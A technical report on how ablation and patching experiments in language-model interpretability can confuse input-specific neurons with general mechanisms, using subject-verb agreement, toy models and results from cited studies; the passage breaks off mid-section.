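# Telling general mechanisms from input-specific effects in ablation studies of language models

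## What an ablation measures, and why a "dog" neuron can pass for a grammar neuron

Mechanistic interpretability studies what the parts of a neural network do and how they jointly produce its behaviour. One of its standard tools is ablation, in which researchers replace the activity of one part of the model with a value meant to remove the information in it, such as zero or the part's average, and then see what gets worse. If the model then favours the right verb form less strongly, the part often belongs to the model's machinery for verbs. But a part with no general connection to verbs can produce the same result, and the ablation score alone does not separate the two cases.

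### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. For every position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token itself. Each layer in turn adds to this vector, so the vector is the sum of the original token representation and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

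Each layer adds to the stream in two ways. Its attention heads move information between positions. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a head can bring information about "keys" to the position where the model predicts the verb. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each number that goes into the second multiplication is the activity of one MLP neuron. A neuron responds to a pattern in the residual stream by adding a fixed direction to the stream, in proportion to its activity. A "component" is a neuron, a head, a direction in activation space, or any other part that one can intervene on.

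Pythia-1b, a small model that researchers often study, has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, for a total of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons. Researchers studying grammar have to find the few that matter for it.

### Subject-verb agreement as a test case

A present-tense English verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "The key is on the table" and "The keys are on the table". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested whether a neural network could learn this rule. They chose it because it depends on sentence structure and not on word order alone. In "The key to the cabinets is", the verb agrees with "key", even though "cabinets" is nearer. Linguists call a noun like "cabinets" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the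 subject.

A network can do well at predicting verb number without using the rule that a verb agrees with its subject. Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in 0.83% of cases. A version that received only the common nouns, in order, was still wrong in just 4.2%, because most sentences are easy. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning that its number differed from the subject's, the full network was wrong in about 6% of cases and the nouns-only version in 46%. We therefore can't tell from a high score on ordinary sentences how a model reached it, which is a good reason to examine the model's internals.

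Studies of subject-verb agreement usually use minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ in only one property, such as "The key" and "The keys". They usually measure the agreement margin, which is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form to the incorrect one. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), any mechanism for agreement must at least recognise and store the subject's number, carry that information to the position where the verb should come, and favour the matching form.

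A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and a single attention head carry most of the agreement signal in pythia-1b. It is therefore reasonable to look for agreement neurons, at least in that model, but they are hard to distinguish from neurons that only appear to handle agreement.

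### Mediators and indirect effects

The reasoning behind these experiments comes from medical statistics. James Robins and Sander Greenland analysed direct and indirect effects in a 1992 paper in *Epidemiology*. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that also hold in nonlinear systems and can be used to trace an effect along chosen causal paths. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Aspirin is a mediator because the drug changes how much of it patients take, and that amount affects the outcome. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that runs through aspirin, one would withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken while on the drug.

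This is nearly impossible with patients, since nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They point out that one can run the same prompt through a model under any intervention and compare the outputs directly. In their analysis, neurons and attention heads play the role of the aspirin.

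They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. When "man" replaced "nurse", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%. This shift is the total effect of changing the word. They then tested how much of it they could reproduce by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and giving one component the value it takes on "man". *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to subject-verb agreement, switching the subject between singular and plural and measuring the effect of one neuron at a time.

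Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, write the indirect effect of a mediator V as

IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

Here x is the prompt, m is the quantity being measured, v is V's value when the model runs normally on x, and v′ is the value that replaces it. The "do" marks an intervention, in which the experimenter sets V's value directly.

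Some invented numbers show how it works. Let m be the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are".

- On "The key" the model gives "is" 0.30 and "are" 0.05, so m is 0.25.
- On "The keys" it gives "is" 0.04 and "are" 0.34, so m is −0.30. Changing the noun's number has moved m by 0.55, which is the total effect.
- Now the prompt is "The key" again, but one neuron has the value it takes on "The keys". The model gives "is" 0.24 and "are" 0.09, so m is 0.15. The neuron's indirect effect is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, a little under a fifth of the total.

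The last step is a paired swap because the replacement value comes from the other half of a minimal pair. An ablation uses the same formula with a different v′. If the experimenter sets the neuron to its average over many texts and m falls to 0.20, the effect is 0.05. The swap shows what happens when the neuron's value changes as it would if the subject switched between singular and plural. The ablation shows whether any of the information in the component was necessary for the task, as Mueller and colleagues put it, and that information may have nothing to do with grammatical number.

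The choice of m matters too. Suppose that ablating some other neuron halves the probability of every verb after "The key", so that "is" drops to 0.15 and "are" to 0.025. The difference between them falls from 0.25 to 0.125, which looks like a larger effect than either of the two above. Yet the model still prefers "is" by six to one, as it did before the ablation. The neuron made verbs more likely but did not affect which form the model preferred. A margin in log probabilities, like the one Yao and colleagues use, depends only on the ratio, so it would not change here. Using that margin avoids this misleading result, but it does not prevent some others.

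### The "dog" neuron

In an appendix to their survey, Mueller and colleagues describe a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may lower the probability of "is" relative to "are" after a subject like "the dog", in which case a search for agreement neurons will find it. They call it "a highly input-specific neuron" that does not, in isolation, reveal anything general about how models handle agreement. Their term for such a component is a spurious mediator, as opposed to a conceptually relevant one.

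They offer this as an illustration, not an experimental result, but such neurons exist. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched the OPT family of models for neurons that respond to one to five tokens and almost nothing else. A qualifying neuron was active at least 95% of the time that its tokens appeared, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 such neurons. The tokens were usually variants of one word. One neuron responded to "weather" with and without a capital letter. Another responded to "school", "schools" and "schooling" alike, so its being on or off doesn't distinguish a singular subject from a plural one.

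A "dog" detector could affect the verb in at least two ways. First, Voita and colleagues found that an active token detector tends to raise the probability of words likely to come next, such as "patterns" and "conditions" after "weather". In ordinary text, "dog" comes before "is" far more often than before "are", so a "dog" detector could have learned to promote "is" as one of many likely next words, much as it might promote "food". Ablating the neuron would remove that support for "is". Second, more than 80% of the detectors also pushed the residual stream away from the token that had activated them, as if to remove a word that was no longer needed. Ablating such a neuron leaves more of "dog" in the stream than later layers normally receive, and they may respond in ways unrelated to grammatical number.

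A "dog" neuron can pass for a grammar neuron because researchers usually average a component's effect over many prompts and rank components by that average. The invented figures below show how much the ranking can hide. The first five columns of numbers give the drop in the agreement margin when each of three neurons is ablated, and the last gives the drop in the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

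| Neuron | "The dog" | "The key" | "The author" | "The car" | Average | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects "dog" | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Carries the subject's number | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Disturbs many predictions | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

All three have the same average effect on agreement, so that column alone gives no reason to prefer one to another. Testing only "The dog" would put the detector first by a wide margin.

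### Too narrow and too broad

The "dog" detector is misleading because its effect is limited to one word, while the claim is about subjects in general. Testing more words would reveal this, since the neuron is inactive on "The key" and removing it there changes little or nothing.

The neuron in the bottom row would pass that test easily, because ablating it affects agreement with every noun, as ablating a real agreement neuron should. But the "Paris" column shows that its effect is too broad. Later layers may depend on it for almost everything they do, so that removing it makes all the model's predictions less certain, including those about verbs. Or it may serve a handful of unrelated purposes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts and if intervening on it changes the behaviour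 tied to each. Such neurons are common. One of them might carry number on some inputs and something quite different on others. It would then be part of the agreement mechanism, but ablating it would measure more than agreement.

An effect that extends beyond subject-verb agreement can also support a claim about a neuron. If a neuron affected both verbs and reflexive pronouns ("the key itself", "the keys themselves"), that would support the claim that it carries grammatical number, which governs both, but count against the claim that it serves verbs alone.

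A spurious mediator has a causal effect, unlike a spurious correlation in statistics, which has no causal link behind it. The experimenter changed only the neuron, and the output changed. Repeating the experiment will give the same result, and more data of the same kind will only make the estimate more precise. The mistake is to conclude that the "dog" neuron is part of how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects because it affects the choice between "is" and "are" on these prompts. That conclusion needs evidence that the ablation did not supply.

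Mueller and colleagues judge a study's success by its goal, which may be to explain a behaviour, test a hypothesis about it, or find where to edit the model. The "dog" neuron could be exactly what an engineer needs to explain why a model makes errors on sentences about dogs, but it is the wrong find for a linguist asking whether the model has anything like a rule.

The "dog" neuron may still matter to the linguist, because any agreement mechanism has to start from facts about particular English words, such as that "dog" is singular and "children" is plural. A neuron that responds to one noun and passes on whether it is singular or plural would do part of the first job on Yao and colleagues' list, and many such neurons together might do all of it. This is why the words "in isolation" matter in the survey's account. Ablating one neuron and averaging the effect over a set of prompts cannot show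 whether the neuron is a small part of a general mechanism or only has an effect specific to one word.

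## How the prompts and the replacement value decide which neurons are found

Whether a search for agreement neurons finds the "dog" neuron depends partly on which prompts the experimenter runs and which value replaces the neuron's own. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues warn that different replacement values uncover different kinds of components. Researchers use at least six kinds of replacement value, and each removes something slightly different.

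### Six replacement values

Zero ablation sets the component's activity to 0. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that this removes both the component's average activity over many prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. The deviation carries what the component registers about the current prompt, which for a number neuron includes whether the subject is singular. The average is the same for every prompt, but the later layers were trained with it present. Zero ablation therefore finds components that carry grammatical number or anything else the prediction uses, as well as components whose steady output the rest of the model needs. It misses components that are already at 0 on the test prompts, such as a "cat" detector on sentences about dogs, and those whose work other components take over.

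Zero is not inherently a neutral value for the model, since a neuron's usual activity may be far from zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which measures how necessary and specific proposed circuits are, calls zero an arbitrary choice for this reason, although its main experiments use it.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only the output's deviation from that average, so the method doesn't find components that contribute the same amount on every prompt. The components it does find, including the "dog" neuron, carry some information about the prompt, but that information can be of any kind.

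How much the results of zero and mean ablation differ depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1% of units most involved in each of several grammatical phenomena and ablated them both ways. In five models, including Llama and Mistral, the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. Average activity in those models is close to 0, so both methods replace a unit's activity with almost the same value. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ clearly from 0, the correlation was only 0.541. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little difference in a Llama model. Removing the five heads that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems lowered performance by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation.

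Mean ablation isn't always more useful than zero ablation, though it is often described as more principled. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation gave more variable results, so it used zero ablation. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study used zero ablation instead, and took a large effect as evidence only that the model depends on the heads under complete removal.

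Resampling replaces the component's activity with its activity on another, randomly chosen prompt. The inserted value is always one that the component really takes, whereas a mean may not be. A neuron that is at 0 on half the prompts and at 2 on the rest has a mean of 1, but is never at 1. However, the new value also brings in information about the other prompt. On "The key", a number neuron might receive its value from "The cars" and push the model towards "are", or receive it from "The car" and change nothing. Resampling finds and misses roughly the same neurons as mean ablation, but its results vary more from prompt to prompt. Some papers use the term "resample ablation" differently. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list it as another name for activation patching in general, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it for what this report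 calls a paired swap.

Adding noise means adding a random number to the original value, so the information is still there but later layers can't use it reliably. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examines a common variant in which experimenters add noise to the vectors that represent the key words at the input, then restore one component to its normal value and measure how much of the right answer comes back. Noise finds components that the output is sensitive to, for whatever reason, and can miss a component whose signal is strong enough to survive it. Mueller and colleagues' survey groups noise with zero and mean ablation because the random number doesn't represent any particular contrast.

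With one value per class, the experimenter sorts the prompts into classes and uses the same replacement value for every prompt in a class. For example, every singular prompt might receive the component's average over plural prompts. This removes the difference between the classes and any variation within a class. It finds components that separate singular from plural, but on "The dog" it also changes a neuron that responds equally to "dog" and "dogs", because most plural prompts are not about dogs. It misses components that have the same average in both classes and vary little within them. If the plural prompts happen to contain more animals than the singular ones, an animal neuron will look like a number neuron.

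A paired swap, such as giving "The key" the value from "The keys", changes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, call such an effect "natural" because the neuron takes a value it would have on a real input, rather than a constant such as 0 that it may never have. The swap finds components whose activity changes with number, but misses those that agreement depends on whose activity stays the same, such as a neuron that marks a noun as the subject whether it is singular or plural.

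Mueller and colleagues' survey describes these differences as differences in recall and precision. Constant replacements such as zero and the mean have high recall, which means they find most of what matters to the behaviour, but low precision, because much of what they find is unrelated to the concept under study. Paired swaps have high precision and low recall, and class values fall in between. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but whether a paired swap would screen out the "dog" neuron depends on the neuron and the prompts.

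### A toy model with a number neuron and a "dog" neuron

Suppose that a model's preference for "is" over "are", measured as a difference in log probability, is

preference = 2N + 5D

N is a number neuron whose value is +1 when the subject is singular and −1 when it is plural. D is a "dog" detector whose value is 1 on the exact word "dog" and 0 on everything else, including "dogs". The model's preference for the singular verb is 2 on "The key" and −2 on "The keys", so it favours the correct verb by 2 both times. On "The dog", D adds 5 and the preference is 2 + 5 = 7. On "The dogs" the preference is −2, so the model again favours the correct verb by 2.

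Now take ten nouns, one of them "dog", in both singular and plural, for a total of 20 prompts.

- Setting N to 0 lowers the correct margin by 2 on every prompt.
- Setting D to 0 lowers it by 5 on "The dog" and changes nothing on the other 19, so the average loss is 5/20 = 0.25.
- A paired swap turns N from +1 to −1 or from −1 to +1, which lowers the margin by 4 on every prompt.
- A paired swap of D costs 5 on "The dog", where D goes from 1 to 0. On "The dogs" D goes from 0 to 1, and the preference moves from −2 to 3. The model favoured "are" by 2 and now favours "is" by 3, which is another loss of 5. The average is 10/20 = 0.5.

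The same arithmetic on "The dog" and "The dogs" alone gives the lower half of this table.

| Prompts | Replacement | Average loss from N | Average loss from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten nouns, singular and plural | Zero | 2 | 0.25 |
| Ten nouns, singular and plural | Paired swap | 4 | 0.5 |
| "dog" and "dogs" only | Zero | 2 | 2.5 |
| "dog" and "dogs" only | Paired swap | 4 | 5 |

The paired swap doubles every figure but leaves the order unchanged. Under both methods, N is far ahead on ten nouns and D comes first on one noun. Mean ablation and resampling don't help either, because with reference values from the same prompts they give the same averages as zero ablation.

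The swap fails to screen out D because "dog" and "dogs" differ in word form as well as number. They may be separate tokens in the model's vocabulary, and a neuron can respond to one of them without encoding number at all. Within a single pair, number and word form always change together, so no intervention on that pair alone can tell a number neuron from a word-form neuron.

A paired swap screens out a neuron that is equally active on "dog" and "dogs", like the one Voita and colleagues found for "school" and "schools". If such a neuron, B, has a value of 1 on both words and is added to the preference, the preference becomes 2N + 5D + B. The model still gets "The dogs" right, since −2 + 1 is below 0. A paired swap replaces B's value of 1 with another 1, so the preference doesn't change.

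Zero ablation gives a different result, which depends on the prompts. On "The dog", setting B to 0 lowers the correct margin by 1. On "The dogs", it raises the margin by 1, because B was pushing the model towards the wrong verb. These effects cancel, so a study that averages over singular and plural subjects finds no effect. A study that tests only singular subjects finds a loss of 1 and will count B as an agreement neuron. The survey's "dog" neuron could be such a case.

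Testing ten nouns ranks D well below N but doesn't remove it from the results. D's average loss of 0.25 is still above zero, and most of a model's neurons probably have very little effect on agreement, so a researcher who keeps the top few dozen could easily keep D. Testing held-out words would show that D's effect is specific to "dog". On ten further nouns that don't include "dog", D's loss is exactly 0 under both methods, while N's is still 2 or 4. Whatever the replacement value, researchers therefore need to select neurons on one varied list of nouns and measure them on another.

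### What the prompts can hide

Prompts can also hide a real agreement neuron. Suppose the researcher tests ten singular nouns and no plural ones, and uses mean ablation with the average taken over those same prompts. N is +1 on all of them, so the ablation replaces +1 with +1 and shows no effect, even though N contributes most to the answer on nine of the ten prompts. Zero ablation would have found it, with a loss of 2. The reference set therefore has to vary in the property under study, and a paper that reports a mean ablation should specify what it averaged over. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for instance, takes the mean over altered versions of the task's prompts, so that the average reflects the information the ablation is meant to remove.

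The choice of which words to change in the prompt also affects which components are found. Zhang and Nanda tested this on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had mapped the attention heads responsible for this in GPT-2 small, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they changed the second "John", but almost every technique they tried found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary". They suggest that changing different words traces different information through the model.

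In an agreement prompt such as "The key to the cabinets", the experimenter can similarly choose to change the number of "key" or of "cabinets". Changing "key" should reveal components that carry the subject's number, while changing "cabinets" reveals components that respond to the attractor and may cause the model's mistakes.

How much the two prompts differ can also affect which components are found. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads in two ways, once by putting altered values into a normal run and once by putting normal values into an altered run. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. For the task with names, where random names replaced the originals, they correlated at 0.509. The researchers attribute the lower correlation to interaction effects between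 components. Agreement studies are less exposed to this problem because their minimal pairs are very close.

However, close pairs restrict which words can be used. The two prompts have to line up token by token, so Mueller, Xia and Linzen could use only subjects and verbs that the model represents as a single token, and these are mostly very frequent words. Their original sentences often left them with few usable examples, so they wrote a second set with shorter, more common words such as "cats" and "see", which gave consistent results. The most precise replacement value therefore tends to come with a narrow vocabulary, which gives neurons like D more weight in the average.

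### States that the model never reaches

An ablation changes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. After a paired swap on "The key", one neuron has the value it takes for the plural, while thousands of others still have values that go with a singular noun. That combination may never occur with a real prompt. Later layers learned only from combinations that do occur, so their response to a new one may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

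A paired swap can also produce an unnatural state, even though both of the values it combines are natural, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and its natural states fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one natural state lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first neuron's value from the first state and the second neuron's value from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, or about 41% further out than the furthest natural state. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the axes, so swapping single neurons is safe in general only if every combination of their values occurs naturally.

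When an intervention moves a state outside its natural range, Grant and colleagues call the divergence harmless if the later layers are insensitive to the direction of the move, because the output does not change. They call it pernicious if it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind but affects the output after the intervention.

They give an example of a network whose state consists of four numbers and whose output score is positive for inputs of class A and 0 for class B. One of its units is active only when the first two numbers add up to more than the last two, which never happens on natural inputs. A typical class-B state is (0, 0, 1, 0). To turn it into class A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two numbers then add up to 1 and the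 last two to 0.5, so the unit becomes active, and it alone makes the score positive. The intervention produces the expected answer through a unit that the network doesn't use to recognise class A on natural inputs.

Zhang and Nanda found signs of such disruption in GPT-2 small. On normal prompts, its name movers give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When another name replaces the second "John", they attend just as strongly to whichever name is now correct. When noise replaces it, they give 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers brought back the model's full preference after a change of name (a score of 1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise had removed the information and also disturbed the mechanism that uses it. When noise was added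 in GPT-2 XL, the measured effect peaked around layer 16, suggesting that the model retrieves facts there. Replacing the subject with another one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", gave a peak only a fifth to a half as high. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words rather than adding noise wherever suitable pairs exist, but they don't conclude that the larger peak is an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks replacing words gave the sharper result.

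### Proposed remedies

Where no pairs exist, one can look for a less disruptive constant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from the observation that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes information that the component carried, and it can also "spoof" later layers by inserting false information. If we want to know how much the model needs a component, only the deletion should count. They therefore choose the constant that does the least damage:

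a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over prompts x

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction on prompt x, M(x, a) is its prediction when the component has the value a, and L measures how far apart the two are. A constant can't carry information about individual prompts, so a\* deletes as much information as 0 or the mean does. Any extra damage from using 0 or the mean must come from spoofing.

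Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the task with names. For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. By this reckoning, nearly nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation score on this task is extra damage, unrelated to the information the component carries.

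The researchers also tested which constant best approximates the effect of replacing each component's value with its value on a prompt with different names, much as in a paired swap. The table gives the correlation between each method's ranking of the components and the ranking from the prompts with different names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual prompts |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
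| Mean | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 |

Zero ablation is the outlier, and switching to the mean already gives most of the improvement. Li and Janson's results on whole circuits are harder to assess. With 1,000 connections left intact and the rest ablated, circuits found with optimal constants had 62% less error than those found with mean ablation and 32% less than those found with counterfactual prompts. Some of this reduction is expected, because the method fits its constants to keep the error low. Their comparison with a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped by hand is more informative. Under the other methods, a computer search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less error than the hand-mapped one, which would suggest that the manual mapping was poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error.

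Optimal ablation solves the problem of false information but not the problem of the "dog" neuron, because the constant depends on the prompts. If the prompts are all singular, the best constant for N in the toy model is +1, so N again appears to do nothing. If the prompts are "The dog" and "The dogs", no constant can reproduce D's behaviour on both, so D shows a real effect.

Another approach keeps the altered state close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues do this for distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the directions in activation space that best carry a given variable. They add a penalty that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the intended properties. In a small artificial network, this reduced a measure of the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still had the intended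 effect more than 99% of the time. They stress that smaller distances make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

Another option is to run the intervention and flag suspicious results. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags any altered activation more than two standard deviations from the natural distribution. If the intervention also had a sizeable effect on the output, the library classes it as pernicious. This check is easy to apply, but distance from the natural distribution may be the wrong measure.

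In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an unnatural internal state could switch them on. Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the pathways enabled and then disabled to determine exactly which successes depended on them. One of their two tasks was subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet".

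Liu and Chen scored each detector by how often it ranks a success that came through a hidden pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.20 and 0.62. The kind of distance that *reward-lens* uses scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model and the pathway. In many cases, successes through a hidden pathway were closer to natural states than genuine ones. Their explanation is that a small change can be enough to alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a large one.

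The paper's own detector repeats the intervention while holding each neuron later in the model within its range from normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It scored 0.82 or higher whenever the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that also checks combinations did better in most of these cases, but not reliably.

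Liu and Chen then applied the detector to the original models, with no pathways added. When they replaced the whole residual-stream vector at one position with the vector from the paired prompt, none of the successes depended on out-of-range activity. For the other standard interventions, at most 0.8% did. This is reassuring for paired swaps on agreement, but the same check detected at most 2.6% of the cases in which only the combination was abnormal. Liu and Chen also did not test zero ablation or swaps of single neurons, and Grant and colleagues' proof concerns such partial swaps.

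Liu and Chen got a less reassuring result in Qwen2.5-7B when they barred DAS from using the most obvious directions, so that it had to find another way to change the verb. About 30% of its successes then depended on out-of-range activity. They describe these successes only as candidates for a wrong mechanism, because the true mechanism is unknown. Still, findings need more careful checking when a method searches harder for something that changes the output.

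### How the output measure changes the ranking

The same ablations can give different rankings when researchers measure the output differently. Zhang and Nanda studied where GPT-2 XL processes the subject of a factual prompt, using both the probability of the correct answer and the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct and an incorrect answer. The logit difference equals the difference in log probability, so it corresponds to the agreement margin. With word replacement, the last token of the subject appeared 4.33 times as important as the middle ones when measured by probability, and 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the figures were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token ranked above the middle ones by probability but below them by logit difference.

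Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the right name. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the altered prompt left the right name with a probability of 0.03. Restoring either head could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, which is barely distinguishable from the variation among ordinary heads. They found only one of the two heads when they measured probability, but both when they measured the logit difference.

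Agreement studies have used other measures too. Mueller, Xia and Linzen divide the probability of the incorrect verb form by that of the correct one, and average the relative change in this ratio over all prompts. Other studies count how often the model still prefers the correct form. The toy model shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The next table again uses the ten nouns, each in singular and plural, with natural logarithms.

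| Measure | N, zero | D, zero | N, swap | D, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of log-probability margin | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Average relative rise in incorrect/correct ratio | 6.4 | 7.4 | 53.6 | 14.7 |
| Prompts with the wrong verb preferred, out of 20 | 0 (19 ties) | 0 | 19 | 1 |

Under zero ablation, D ranks above N when the measure is the ratio, even though D affects only one of the 20 prompts. A loss of 2 in log probability multiplies the ratio by about 7, and a loss of 5 multiplies it by about 148. One prompt with a rise of 147 therefore increases the average more than 20 prompts with a rise of 6.4 each. Ten varied nouns were enough to rank D below N when the measure was the log-probability margin, but they are not enough with the ratio. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio, instead of the ratio itself, removes the problem.

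Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it changes only when the model's preference switches to the other verb. Setting D to 0 reduces the margin on "The dog" from 7 to 2, but the model still prefers "is", so accuracy stays the same. That is convenient here, but accuracy would also fail to reveal a real number neuron if several others did the same job and each contributed only a little.

The choice of replacement value can also make ablations and swaps appear to contradict each other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that swapping any single component can reverse a decision that no single ablation reverses. Suppose two components each contribute 0.5 to a total preference of 1. Removing either leaves 0.5, so the decision stands, and a researcher who ran only this ablation would call both components dispensable. But if one of them contributes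 −1 on the paired prompt, swapping in that value changes the total to −0.5 and flips the decision. The ablation's effect depends on how much the component contributes on the original prompt, while the swap's effect depends on how much its contribution differs between the two prompts.

The scoring rule also matters. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) counts a minimal pair as correct only if the model prefers the right continuation on both prompts. A model that always preferred "is" would score 50% on ordinary accuracy and 0 under this rule. The stricter rule would therefore detect an ablation that removes the model's ability to distinguish singular from plural subjects and leaves it with a fixed preference for one verb form. If the test used only singular subjects, that model could get a perfect score.

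## Backup components and interactions that hide or inflate a neuron's effect

In the toy model with N and D, the two neurons' contributions add up, so removing one leaves the other's contribution unchanged. In a real model, removing a component also changes the input to later components, which may then contribute more or less than before. The measured loss includes these changes. Ablating a neuron that carries grammatical number can therefore have almost no effect on the loss, and ablating a component that does nothing on its own can have a large one.

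### Backup heads and the hydra effect

The best-known case comes from indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than repeat "John". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task, including three called name movers. Removing all three did little damage because other heads took over, and the researchers labelled eight of these "backup name movers".

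Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups compensate. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, later layers compensated. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads whenever it lost one. The more general term is self-repair.

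In an ordinary ablation study, a primary component and its backup both seem unimportant, the primary because the backup makes up for its loss and the backup because it is inactive while the primary works. In an invented example, neuron P supplies an agreement margin of 2, neuron R is inactive unless P is missing, and neuron Z never does anything.

| Neurons removed | Agreement margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
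| P | 1.8 |
| R | 2 |
| Z | 2 |
| P and R | 0 |
| P and Z | 1.8 |

Ablating one neuron at a time gives P a score of 0.2 and both R and Z a score of 0. Only removing two neurons at once shows that R matters and Z does not. Gong and colleagues prove that any score based only on a component's activity, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can give a completely dormant backup the same value as an irrelevant component.

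### Removing a component and restoring it

Most cases are less extreme than R. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure how far a component's effect depends on the rest of the model by running the paired swap in both directions. Let a be the normal prompt and a′ the altered one. Y(a) is the model's margin on the normal prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is its margin on the same prompt when component M has the value it takes on a′. Putting the altered value into the normal run measures the natural indirect effect:

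NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

This is the indirect effect that most studies report. Putting the normal value into the altered run measures the pure indirect effect:

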